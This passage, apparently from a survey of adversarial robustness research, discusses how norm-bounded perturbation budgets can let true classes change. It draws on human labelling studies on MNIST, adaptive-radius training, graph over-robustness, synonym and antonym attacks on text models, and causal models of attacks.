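At ε = 0.99, the robustness score ranks the two classifiers in the wrong order. The classifier that follows the oracle everywhere scores zero because it changes its answer when the class changes. The classifier that uses x₂ scores 98 per cent, although the attacker can make it disagree with the oracle on every input. Ordinary accuracy barely distinguishes them.

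Tramèr and colleagues suggest a similar example with real digits. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts the 8s fairly well, and it withstands ℓ∞ noise of 0.4. But it is presumably a poor sign of an 8 in general, since people can write any digit with a thick or thin pen.

A feature can therefore be robust without being a content feature. Robustness in a norm depends on how far apart the feature's values are relative to the budget. In the artificial task, the values of x₂ are 2 apart and those of x₁ are 1 apart. Recording x₁ in units a quarter as large would make its values ±2, and a budget of 0.99 could no longer change the class. The x₁ classifier would then be robust, although the same fact about the world would still determine the class.

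The artificial task also contains many weaker features, from x₃ onwards, which Tramèr and colleagues use to explain why ordinary training produces overly sensitive models. This explanation does not work as stated, because the labelling mistakes are independent of these features. Once x₁ is known, the weaker features add nothing to the prediction, so the most accurate classifier uses x₁ alone. The conclusion about x₂ does not depend on this explanation.

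The row for ε = 0.4 is more important for the dispute. When the budget is below 0.5, the class-change distance in this task, the x₁ classifier has the better robust accuracy, and the objective gives no reason to switch to x₂. The task therefore explains why overly large budgets do harm, but not why even models trained on small budgets were more prone to invariance errors than an undefended model in the experiments by Tramèr and colleagues with human-labelled digits.

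Randomising x₂ during training would make it useless for prediction and force a model to use x₁. This is data augmentation, and it requires knowing beforehand that x₂ is irrelevant. On digits, augmentation with small rotations and shifts made robust models agree with people more often, but models trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

### Letting the radius vary

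One reply is that the radius could vary by picture, with a small ball for the faint E and a large one for the bold E. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) argue in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* that a budget of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 pictures and needlessly small for others. They show a picture of a bird whose ball contains pictures of a deer, and they attribute the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures to such balls.

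Ideally, each picture's radius would be as large as possible without including pictures from another class. Since nobody knows that radius in advance, Balaji and colleagues adjust it during training. After an initial period with a fixed radius, they attack each picture at a radius slightly larger than its current one. The radius grows if the model keeps its answer, and shrinks if the model fails at both the larger radius and the current one.

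On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered images from 83.2 to 87.3 per cent, while robust accuracy at 8/255 fell only from 42.4 to 41.2 per cent under the longest attack. The trade-off was larger for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the comparison model had a fixed budget of 16/255 and the attacks tried to make the models predict a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Size of attack (ℓ∞) | Accuracy, fixed radius | Accuracy, varying radius |
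|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| 8/255 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 12/255 | 44.7% | 39.9% |
| 16/255 | 35.8% | 22.7% |

These gains in accuracy are real, but they don't establish that the original balls contained other classes. Yang and colleagues measured distances between CIFAR-10 test and training pictures, and the closest pair with different labels was 0.220 apart, seven times the budget of 8/255. So no deer in the test set lies inside the ball of a training bird, and the deer in the illustration can't directly explain the test errors.

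The method also relies on the model's predictions to locate where the class changes. A successful attack may have turned a picture of a bird into a picture of a deer, in which case the radius should shrink, or the model may have misclassified a picture that still shows a bird, in which case it needs more training there. The rule shrinks the radius in both cases. In the artificial task, a model that relies on x₁ would get a radius of about 0.5, which matches the class-change distance. A model that relies on x₂ would withstand every attack below 1, so its radius would grow to about 1, twice that distance. The procedure would therefore reinforce whichever feature the model had already learned to use.

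Balaji and colleagues report that images with small radii often looked ambiguous and turned into a visibly different class at a budget of 16/255, while those with large radii stayed recognisable. This suggests that the model's boundary and the human one are related, but it doesn't measure ε*(x).

Several related methods also depend on the model's own boundary. *MMA Training* (2018) ties each perturbation to the picture's margin, its distance from the nearest point where the model's prediction changes, and shows that adversarial training with too large a fixed ε need not increase this margin. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* (2022), found that adversarial training widens the margin too much in certain adversarial directions, which reduces accuracy. They counter this by adding deliberately mislabelled examples to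 the training data and report better accuracy without a loss of robustness. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) identify a similar problem in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*. Both papers call a margin excessive because it reduces accuracy on natural pictures, which doesn't show that people see another class within it.

Researchers still disagree about whether to give pictures near the boundary more weight or smaller perturbations. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller perturbations on CIFAR-10 pictures that the model classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Reducing the training perturbation on these pictures from 8/255 to 0.8/255 or to zero barely affected the model's final robustness, and a suitably reduced perturbation improved accuracy. Reducing it on the other pictures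 seriously damaged robustness. However, a picture that is misclassified after a change of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, is close to the model's boundary but not necessarily to a person's.

### Whether a varying radius escapes the dilemma

Two theoretical papers define the ideal radius without reference to the model in training. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) base it on the Bayes classifier, the most accurate classifier possible for the data. They propose that the learned classifier should be constant on the largest ball around each picture where the Bayes classifier is constant. They also show that using the same radius for every picture is risky, because in some cases a radius slightly above the safe value makes the most robust classifier and the most accurate one disagree on half of the data.

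Since nobody knows the Bayes classifier, they concede that their measure is "not technically a valid loss function". As a substitute, they give each picture a radius of up to half its distance to the nearest example with another label. Balls of this size never overlap with balls around examples of another class. But the faint E could get a radius of 0.175 or more, although a change of only 0.1 turns it into an F.

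Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, give up the ball altogether. Their ideal classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever data can occur and gives any other picture the label of the nearest picture that can occur. Around each x, the protected region contains every picture that is closer to x than to any possible example of another class:

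V_x = { x′ : dist(x, x′) < dist(x′, nearest example of another class) }

This region can stretch a long way in directions where there are no other classes. The ideal classifier provably keeps its answer on all these regions without losing accuracy, and no equally accurate classifier can be robust on larger regions around every picture. With enough data, a vote among the k nearest examples approaches this ideal, provided that k grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples.

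Varying the ball's radius by picture avoids only one side of the dilemma. Even the best radius for the bold E, just under 9, leaves out the brightened E. The conflict is between different directions from the same picture, so varying the radius between pictures can't remove it.

The regions of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri can avoid both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance. For example, suppose the data contain the bold E and the bold F, both in normal light. The brightened E is 19.5 from the E and 21.7 from the F in ℓ2, so it belongs to the protected region of the E, and the classifier labels it correctly. That region also excludes the F, as it should.

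But suppose the data contain the E only in normal light and the F only in bright light. The brightened E is then 7.5 from the bright F and 19.5 from the E in normal light, so the classifier labels it an F. Likewise, the F in normal light is 9 from the E and 19.6 from the bright F, so the classifier labels it an E. The classifier has made one error of sensitivity and one of invariance. When light and letter go together in the data, it labels the missing combinations by pixel distance and gets them wrong. In principle, a few exceptions in the data would be enough to correct this. In the task with x₁ and x₂, the ideal classifier follows x₁ as long as the data contain some examples where the two disagree, however rare.

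Lemma 4 doesn't apply directly to methods that vary the radius. An aligned distance has to order every pair of pictures correctly, whereas these methods need only one safe radius or region for each training picture, and a cautious choice can provide that for many pictures. But finding the largest safe radius still requires knowledge of the oracle. Each method instead uses the current model, the nearest example with another label, or a distance chosen in advance.

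People can supply part of this knowledge. If they agree that one altered picture inside the ball belongs to another class, the radius is too large for the original picture. Proving that a radius is safe is much harder, because people can't look at every picture in the ball.

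## Experiments that change the true class inside the allowed set

Tramèr and colleagues looked for allowed perturbations that change the true class of handwritten digits in MNIST. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained strongly robust models, and many researchers considered it nearly solved. If training on norm balls makes models ignore real changes of class, the fault should appear first in models that withstand large perturbations.

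### Turning one digit into another

The attack compares a test digit, such as an 8, with training digits of other classes, without using a model. Before each comparison, it may rotate the training digit by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels in a picture 28 pixels wide, shear it by up to 20 per cent and resize it by up to 50 per cent. It then picks the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, perhaps a 3.

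Copying the whole 3 would change more pixels than necessary, because the two digits also differ in slant and thickness. So the program marks the pixels that differ by more than half the brightness range, groups them into clusters, and tries every combination of clusters on the 8. A generative model trained on digits of each class scores how plausible each result is. In one example with three clusters, changing a single cluster turned the 8 into a 3. This step halved the number of changed pixels on average, and the successful pictures differed from the originals by a mean of 25.9 of the 784 pixels.

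For ℓ∞, the program instead moves every pixel towards a digit of another class, by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in an editor that enforced the limit.

Since the attack doesn't depend on a model, the researchers could collect human labels once and use them to test every model. But the attack also doesn't target any particular model's weaknesses, so a model that classifies these pictures correctly may still fail on other pictures.

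### How often people changed their answer

The researchers automatically generated 100 pictures for ℓ0 and 100 for each ℓ∞ budget. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people who labelled the picture agreed on a new class. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90 per cent agreed on the other two, so careless labelling can't explain much of the change in labels.

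| Alteration | Pictures that people assigned to a new class |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The ℓ0 figure of 55 successes is probably a little too high. The paper also reports 34 pictures that people still read as the original digit and 18 without agreement, which makes 107 pictures out of 100. In an earlier workshop version of the study, Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 successes in the text, which would bring the total to 100, but 55 per cent in the table. For an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3, they give 14 in the text and 21 per cent in the table. The larger numbers probably count all pictures whose most common answer had changed, whether or not 70 per cent of people agreed on it. Both papers use this looser rule to choose the pictures for comparing models.

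Some of the balls contain digits of another class. Mądry and colleagues used the budget of 0.3 for MNIST, and people assigned a new class to about a quarter of the handmade pictures at that budget. The budget is less than half the smallest distance Yang and colleagues measured between MNIST digits with different labels, but an attacker can draw digits that aren't in the dataset.

The program misses many changes of class, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a ball contains none. At 0.4, the program changed people's answers on 37 per cent of the pictures, while a person with an editor changed them on 88 per cent. The large jump from 0.3 to 0.4 in the handmade pictures may come from contrast. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can dim an unwanted white stroke only to 0.7 and brighten a new one only to 0.3, so the old stroke still stands out. A budget of 0.4 allows 0.6 and 0.4, which halves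 the difference in brightness.

### How the models answered

Tramèr and colleagues then gave six models the automatically generated pictures that had changed the human label, and counted how often each model's answer matched the new label. Two of the models were adversarially trained, one in ℓ∞ and one in ℓ2. ABS (analysis by synthesis) classifies a digit by how well a learned model of each class can reproduce it, and Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white. Another model uses a sparse Fourier transform to resist ℓ0 changes. The second column of the table gives ordinary robust accuracy, which counts the old label as correct.

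| Model | Robust accuracy, ℓ0 attack on 25 pixels | Agreement with people, ℓ0 | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| ℓ∞ training, ε = 0.3 | 0% | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse Fourier | 45% | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| ℓ2 training, ε = 2 | 40% | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

An asterisk marks changes outside that defence's threat model. These show how the model behaves but don't contradict its designers' claims. Every defended model agreed with people less often than the undefended one in all three columns, though all three figures for the ℓ2-trained model have an asterisk. On the ℓ0 pictures, the undefended network followed the change of class 80 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 58 per cent for the defended models.

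Among the defended models, the link between higher robustness and lower agreement with people is weaker. Binary-ABS had the highest ℓ0 robust accuracy but not the lowest agreement, and the ℓ∞-trained model had no ℓ0 robustness yet agreed with people only 56 per cent of the time. The ℓ∞ 0.3 column is based on about 21 pictures, so one picture changes a result by nearly five percentage points. Agreement is often lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 because a picture that changes class with less distortion is also less likely to change a model's answer.

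The comparison with the undefended model is less secure than it looks in the table. In the workshop version by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended network matched people's labels on only 54 per cent of the ℓ0 pictures, slightly less often than ABS or the ℓ∞-trained model. The defended models' ℓ0 scores are the same in both papers. So whether all the defended models look worse depends partly on which undefended network they are compared with.

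### A valid proof about the old label

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a certified model by Zhang and colleagues (2019). For at least 87 per cent of the test digits, the model provably gives the test label under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. It gave the old label on 96 of the 100 automated pictures at that budget, which include those on which people had kept their answer. Its labels matched people's on 63 per cent of the 100 pictures, or 60 per cent according to the paper's introduction. On the handmade pictures they matched on 12 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

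These two scores follow almost entirely from the human study. People assigned 37 per cent of the automated pictures and 88 per cent of the handmade ones to a new class. A model that always gave the old label would therefore agree with them on the other 63 and 12 per cent, as the certified model did. No model with a perfect certificate at 0.4 could do better.

The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the classifier keeps the old label, which is wrong wherever the true class has changed. Certifying 100 per cent of the test digits instead of 87 per cent would guarantee more of these errors. The set of allowed changes has to be made smaller or given a different shape, because a better proof cannot correct the labels it relies on.

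### Changing only the training radius

The six models differ in design as well as training, so Tramèr and colleagues also trained a single network design at ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and tested each version on the same altered digits. Larger budgets raised robust accuracy and lowered agreement with people. The same happened with ℓ1 training, which they used in place of ℓ0 training because it is easier to optimise. Raising the ℓ1 budget from 5 to 15 increased robust accuracy against ℓ0 attacks from 41 to 65 per cent, while agreement with people on the ℓ0 pictures fell.

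Adversarial training with small budgets, even those below 0.1, also hurt performance on the altered digits. This counts somewhat against the view that a small ball is a harmless minimum requirement, but it doesn't refute it. The altered digits lie at 0.3 or 0.4, well outside a ball of 0.1, so the requirement may still be correct inside that ball.

A model trained at 0.2 was not robust beyond that radius, keeping the old label on only 6 per cent of digits under a tailored attack at 0.3. Yet on the altered digits at 0.3 and above, it kept the old, now wrong, label more often than the undefended model did. These results are compatible because a tailored attack searches for any pattern that changes the model's output, whereas the altered digits contain only the changes that make them look like another class. A model can ignore those changes and still be vulnerable to patterns that mean nothing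 to people.

Augmenting the training data with small rotations and shifts reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and made the models harder to train as the budget grew. The researchers expected this difficulty, because a model can't easily accept many tilted and shifted 3s while also treating some of them as altered 8s. Their attack also uses rotations and shifts, so this augmentation was unusually well matched to the test.

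### How far the digit study reaches

All these results come from one simple dataset. The budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten and thirteen times the 8/255 that is common for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same tradeoff on photographs once researchers can train strongly robust models for them. Testing this prediction requires people to look at photographs altered at the budgets in use.

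*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* tests large perturbations meant to leave a network's label unchanged, using photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network still gave every picture its original label, while a separately trained network recognised 48.5 per cent of the most heavily altered ones. A pilot with five people also found a gap between people and the model. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success, and a model's robustness to small perturbations was almost uncorrelated with its resistance to this attack.

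This attack destroys the object instead of turning it into another one, so the oracle's answer becomes "garbage" and not a new class. It also succeeds almost every time on ordinary models, so adversarial training couldn't make the fault much worse. The experiment therefore confirms that photograph classifiers can be extremely invariant, but it can't test whether norm balls cause that invariance.

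### Training against both kinds of error

A natural response is to add the altered digits to the training data with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They generated 500 digits with Tramèr and colleagues' published algorithm, and ten people labelled them. They tested on 100 digits with ordinary perturbations of up to 0.3 and 100 handmade digits whose class had changed.

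| Training | Accuracy, unaltered digits | Accuracy, perturbed digits | Accuracy, digits with a new class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Perturbed digits only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Perturbed digits, then digits with a new class | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training alone lowered accuracy on the digits with a new class by 22 percentage points, which agrees with the earlier study. Training on perturbed digits and digits with a new class, one after the other, recovered some of that accuracy but lost much of the robustness to perturbations. Training on both together worked better, but the model still did worse than an ordinary model on digits with a new class and worse than an adversarially trained one on perturbed digits.

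The best training method therefore depends on which errors an attacker will try to cause. Rauter and colleagues calculate that joint training gives the highest combined score if 43 to 90 per cent of attacks change the true class. Training on perturbations alone is better below that range, and ordinary training is better above it.

Further training with the algorithm's own labels instead of human ones reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on unaltered digits to 7.9 per cent. The algorithm's labels aren't reliable, so anyone who wants to train on its pictures needs people to label them first.

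Part of the conflict would remain even with more data. If an altered digit lies inside the training ball of the original, adversarial training labels it as the old class and the added example labels it as the new one. But 500 examples are very few, and even the ordinary model did not improve on handmade digits after training on them (80.0 per cent before, 77.9 after). With only 100 test pictures of each kind, most of these percentages have a sampling error of three to five points. The joint model reached 87 and 76 per cent at an earlier point in training, which suggests that a more stable procedure would do better, though choosing a stopping point from test scores overstates the model's accuracy.

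### Graphs whose true classes are computable

People can label a digit, but they can't look at a network of thousands of connected users and judge whether one user's class has changed. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) used a calculation instead of a human panel. They studied graph neural networks, which classify each node of a graph from its own features and its connections. The usual budget for attacks on these models is an ℓ0 limit on how many connections, or edges, an attacker may add or remove.

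The researchers generated artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes. They assigned each node to one of two classes by a coin toss, then gave it features that vary around the average for its class. Two nodes are connected with probability 0.63 per cent if they share a class and 0.15 per cent if they don't, so a node has about four edges on average. Because the researchers know these probabilities, they can calculate the most likely class of any node in any altered graph. They use this calculation, the Bayes classifier, as the oracle.

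Small budgets often changed a node's most likely class. When the features were moderately informative, with class averages one standard deviation apart, adding one edge to a node of the other class changed the most likely class for 9.1 per cent of nodes. Adding three such edges changed it for 46.8 per cent, and adding two more edges than the node already had changed it for 99.4 per cent. The effect was much weaker when the features alone almost determined the class.

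Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust if it keeps its answer after the most likely class has changed, which is the graph version of an invariance error. They measured what share of a model's apparent robustness was of this kind:

over-robustness = 1 − (robustness up to the change of class) / (total measured robustness)

With less informative features and a budget equal to the node's number of edges, the share for a standard graph network was 30.3 per cent under an attack that connects a node to nodes of the other class with similar features. It was 11.4 per cent under Nettack, which targets the model's weaknesses, because the model's prediction changed sooner. All the graph networks tested were over-robust, although attackers could also fool them with changes that kept the class. Correcting for over-robustness did not change the ranking of the models under strong attacks, but it could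 change the ranking considerably under weak ones.

A simple addition, label propagation, reduced the share from 30.3 to 20.9 per cent without lowering accuracy, and often improved ordinary robustness too. Label propagation spreads the known labels of training nodes along the edges, so the model uses the labels of a node's neighbours as well as their features. It suits the weaker attack well, because the added neighbours have similar features to the node but the other class's label.

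Gosch and colleagues also prove that accuracy and robustness need not conflict if one penalises both kinds of error and uses the Bayes classifier to decide where the class changes. The Bayes classifier makes neither kind of error by this standard and has the best possible accuracy. Applying the standard requires knowing the Bayes classifier, which is easy for a graph one has generated and generally impossible for a real one. On a real citation graph, half of the nodes with a single edge kept their predicted label through more than ten changes. The researchers suspect over-robustness in the most stable nodes but can't measure it directly.

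"True class" is also ambiguous in these graphs. The generator picks a node's class before drawing the edges, so an attacker who adds edges changes the evidence about the class but not the class the generator picked. A model that keeps its answer is over-robust only if the correct answer is the class that the altered graph suggests. That reading makes sense if an attacker has taken over an honest user's account and the new connections reveal it, but less sense if strangers have merely connected to an honest user.

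Other papers also use a known rule in place of human labels. *AHSG* (2024) uses the Bayes classifier to check whether its attacks on graph networks preserve a node's class, and reports that this classifier is right on 92.4 per cent of nodes before any attack. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies a simpler case, where a known function scores every input. It calls an attack consistent if the model's answer changes while that score stays the same, and counts only consistent attacks in its robust error. The measure therefore doesn't penalise a model for following a real change of class, but unlike the over-robustness score, it doesn't penalise a model for missing one either.

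### Synonyms and antonyms

The same tradeoff can arise without any norm on pixels or edges. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested the language models BERT and RoBERTa on pairs of sentences. In one task, the model judges whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A model is fickle if it changes its answer when an attacker substitutes synonyms, and obstinate if it keeps its answer when an attacker replaces a word with its antonym. In another task, BERT judged two questions about "the difference between analog and digital" systems to be duplicates, and still did so after "difference" became "sameness" in one of them.

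Chen and colleagues then trained the models with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms. On the implication task, this reduced the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 36 to 11 per cent but raised the rate for antonym attacks from 56 to 63 per cent. For RoBERTa, synonym attacks fell from 31 to 10 per cent and antonym attacks rose from 56 to 67 per cent.

The size of the effect depended on the training method. A2T, a more conventional form of adversarial training, reduced synonym attacks less, to 22 per cent for BERT and 20 per cent for RoBERTa, and changed antonym attacks by no more than about one point. On a duplicate-question task, it even lowered BERT's antonym errors from 45 to 36 per cent. Training a model to ignore harmless substitutions therefore doesn't always make it ignore harmful ones.

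The researchers' own method adds a loss term that pulls the model's internal representations of a text and its synonym version together and pushes that of the antonym version away. For BERT on the implication task, this cut the success rate of antonym attacks from 57 per cent under ordinary training to 34 per cent, and that of synonym attacks from 37 to 26 per cent, with no loss of accuracy. SAFER still did far better against synonym attacks alone. As with the digits, the improvement came from training the model on changes that alter the true class as well as changes that preserve it.

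Substituting an antonym is much easier than redrawing a digit, but it doesn't guarantee a new label. If a sentence recommends going out because the weather is great, changing "great" to "bad" makes the reason odd, but the sentence still implies an outdoor activity. The paper uses tasks where an antonym usually changes the answer, but some of the unchanged predictions it counts as obstinate may be correct. The tradeoff also depended on the kind of edit. When the edits added or removed a negation instead of substituting an antonym, SAFER made the models more obstinate on the duplicate-question task but had no significant effect on the implication task.

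## Causal accounts that place the attack outside content

Causal accounts of adversarial vulnerability start from attacks that leave the true class unchanged, unlike redrawing a digit or replacing a word with its antonym. They attribute the model's errors to its reliance on style. Proponents draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and mark where an attacker may interfere. If that point has no influence on the class, the attack should preserve the class, however many pixels it changes. Yet the same researchers often test their models with perturbations from a norm ball.

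### The causes an attacker can reach

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020) start from human vision in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*. A child who has learned what an elephant is can recognise one in any light and anywhere in a photograph. Light and position are causes of the picture, but changing them does not change the animal. They argue that ordinary networks do not account for such changes and so overfit to details that an attacker can manipulate.

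In the causal graph, three groups of causes, Y, M and Z, have arrows into the image X. Y is the label. M contains the causes that someone can manipulate in the given application, such as the position or rotation of a digit. Z contains the remaining causes, such as the writer's handwriting. Neither M nor Z determines the class, so both are style, but the attacker can manipulate only M.

A valid attack is an intervention on M alone. The attacker picks a new value m̃, and the original label and handwriting produce the new picture together with it, where g again renders the picture:

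x̃ = g(y, z, m̃)

Intervening on Y doesn't count because it changes the right answer, and intervening on Z is impossible by definition. The researchers give genetic causes as an example of something that is often hard to change.

This definition doesn't involve a distance. Sliding the bold E to the right is a valid attack even though the change is large in ℓ2, while erasing the bottom bar of the faint E is a small change but not a valid attack. The definition handles both of the cases that the norm ball gets wrong. But someone still has to decide what belongs in M and how far it may vary, since rotating a 6 by a half-turn makes it a 9.

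### How deep CAMA infers the manipulation

The researchers built a model on this graph and called it deep CAMA, for "causal manipulation augmented model". It is a generative classifier, which learns how probable each picture is under each label and then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable label. The model factorises as

p(x, y, z, m) = p(m) · p(z) · p(y) · p(x | y, z, m)

This formula treats the three causes as independent. In real data the label might influence M, but the researchers argue that an intervention removes this influence because the attacker then sets M.

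During training on unaltered digits, M stays at zero, and the model learns how labels and handwriting produce unaltered pictures. The training data may also include manipulated digits. In that case, someone has to mark which pictures are unaltered but doesn't have to describe the manipulation.

To classify a new picture, the model first estimates M from the picture alone. For each possible label, it then samples values of Z that fit the picture, that label and the estimated M. Finally, it compares how probable the picture is under each label. Ideally, the model represents a 7 near the edge as an ordinary 7 combined with a shift. However, M is a list of 32 numbers, and the model has to learn what they stand for.

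M is always zero in the training data of a model trained only on clean digits. Deep CAMA therefore adapts at test time, using manipulated test pictures without their labels. Only the parts of the network that deal with M change, while the parts that render the label and the handwriting stay fixed. This follows from the graph, since an intervention on M does not change how Y and Z affect the picture.

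### Shifted digits and computed attacks

An ordinary network trained on centred MNIST digits did badly on shifted ones. Adding digits shifted in one direction to its training data helped with that direction but made it worse at the other. Without test-time adaptation, deep CAMA was only slightly better than the ordinary network on vertical shifts. Adapting on 1 per cent of the shifted test data was enough to make it clearly better. Adapting to one direction did not hurt its accuracy on the other.

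After training that included shifted digits, the model could also redraw a shifted digit with M set to zero. The digit moved to the centre and kept its identity, which is direct evidence that M had come to represent position. The accuracy comparison is less fair, because deep CAMA, unlike the ordinary network, could learn from the shifted test pictures.

Zhang, Zhang and Li also tried two attacks that follow the slope of the loss: FGSM, which takes a single step, and PGD, which takes many small ones, as adversarial training does. On MNIST, deep CAMA was much more accurate than the ordinary network under both attacks, even though it had trained only on clean digits. Adaptation raised its accuracy under attack by another 20 to 40 percentage points without lowering its accuracy on clean digits.

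For photographs, the researchers used only the aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, because generative classifiers of this kind get fewer than half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures right. Deep CAMA classified 88.85 per cent of the unaltered aeroplanes and frogs correctly, while an ordinary network classified 95.60 per cent correctly. Deep CAMA was again more robust than the ordinary network under attack, and adaptation usually raised its accuracy by 5 to 8 points, but PGD with a budget of 0.2 also defeated the adapted model. The researchers describe scoring the same attacked pictures before and after adaptation, so the gains may not hold against an attacker who computes a new perturbation for the adapted model.

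It is unclear whether these attacks fit the graph. When the researchers define a valid attack, they call recent adversarial attacks a specific type of intervention on M. But when they report the experiments, they write that FGSM and PGD are "not guaranteed to be valid attacks by our definition", because the manipulation depends on Y and might change the true class. In their conclusion, they say the design excludes gradient-based attacks, which depend on both the label and the model under attack.

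An attacker who follows the gradient of the loss uses the correct label and the model's parameters to compute the perturbation, so M carries information about Y, but deep CAMA's formula treats M and Y as independent. The results on FGSM and PGD are therefore evidence that deep CAMA resists some attacks that its graph doesn't describe. Other researchers had already found generative classifiers more robust than ordinary ones, so part of deep CAMA's advantage may come from being a generative classifier and not from separating M and Z.

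The researchers also tested Deep CAMA on artificial measurement data, which allowed a cleaner test because they wrote the causal equations themselves. Each example had a label, the causes of the label, ten effects of it, and five other variables that influence those effects. The attacker could alter the effects and the other variables but not the causes of the label. Deep CAMA again did better than an ordinary network. Its accuracy fell when the researchers gave it a graph with some variables in the wrong place, but it still did better if the mistakes were few. The method therefore needs a roughly correct graph, and the causal equations for photographs are unknown.

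A later paper, *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), keeps the three causes but lets M depend on the label, the input and the network's parameters. The graph can then represent computed attacks, but M now stands for the perturbation itself rather than position or rotation. The paper also uses the same symbols for the image before and after the attack, so the image is both a cause and an effect of M.

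### A separate variable for the perturbation

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, had already avoided this circle by using one variable for the natural picture, X, and another for the attacked picture, X̃. In their graph, content C and style S produce X, and C alone determines the label Y. The perturbation δ, which the paper writes as E, depends on the picture, the label and the parameters θ of the network under attack:

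C → X ← S

C → Y

(X, Y, θ) → δ

X̃ = X + δ

The researchers drew the *CausalAdv* graph from background knowledge because inferring one from images would be very hard. They assume that content and style are independent, which rules out the influence of content on style that von Kügelgen and colleagues allow.

An attack here is an intervention on δ. Setting δ to zero gives the natural data. An attacker instead replaces the equation that produces δ with one that picks the most harmful allowed perturbation:

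δ_adv = the δ in B that maximises loss(h(X + δ), Y)

The classifier is h, and B is the set of valid perturbations. B is a norm ball, since the researchers state in a footnote that they study ℓp-bounded adversarial examples.

The graph puts no limit on δ. The label depends only on C, which comes before the perturbation, so Y stays the same however large δ is. If δ paints over the bottom bar of the bold letter E, people see an F, but Y is still "E", much as in the artificial graphs of Gosch and colleagues. In *CausalAdv*, only the choice of B can exclude such perturbations, and a norm ball excludes them only if its radius is below the class-change distance.

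### How a picture links style to its label

In this graph, style and label are unrelated when the picture is unknown. For example, knowing how bright a room was doesn't help us guess which letter someone photographed there. Style and label can become related once the picture is known, because content and style both affect the picture.

Suppose, for example, that a picture is a single number X = C + S, where C and S are separate coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and the label Y equals C. Before we see X, knowing S doesn't help us predict C. If we see that X = 1, exactly one of the two is 1, so knowing S tells us C. Conditioning on X has connected S to Y along the path S → X ← C → Y.

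Zhang, Gong and colleagues call this connection a spurious correlation. They argue that a network that fits it can do well in training, and on test pictures with the same correlation, even if it ignores the real content. They cite as support an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in which networks trained on incorrectly labelled pictures were still fairly accurate on natural test pictures.

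To find out what an attack changes, they split the prediction by style:

P(Y | X) = Σₛ P(s | X) · P(Y | X, s)

The same formula holds for attacked pictures, with X̃ in place of X. An attack could work through either factor. The first, P(s | X), changes when the style itself changes, for instance when an object gets a new texture. The researchers set this factor aside because imperceptible perturbations hardly ever change style drastically. The remaining factor, P(Y | X, s), is the association between label and style given the picture. They conclude that the attacker makes this association very different from the natural one, and that the network is vulnerable because it relies too heavily on the association.

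This argument depends on a correlation that exists only when the picture leaves the content uncertain. In the single-number example, when X = 2, both C and S must be 1, so the picture already reveals the label and S adds nothing. If the content can always be recovered from the picture, as von Kügelgen and colleagues assume, the path from S to Y carries no extra information. A person looking at a clear photograph of a panda, for example, has little doubt about the animal. The argument might still apply to a network that extracts only part of what the photograph contains, but the graph alone doesn't establish this.

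*CausalAdv* assumes that content and style are independent, so any correlation between them must come from conditioning on the picture. This also differs from the correlation between glasses and brightness that Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen built into their training data.

### What the attacker may not change

*CausalAdv* places the attack outside both content and style. It states that "modifying style variables S is not allowed", and a footnote limits the study to ℓp-bounded perturbations. The introduction says that the attack leaves content alone, because people usually don't notice the perturbation and it doesn't affect their decisions. The researchers reason that if an attacker had changed a factor relevant to the task, both people and networks would change their answers.

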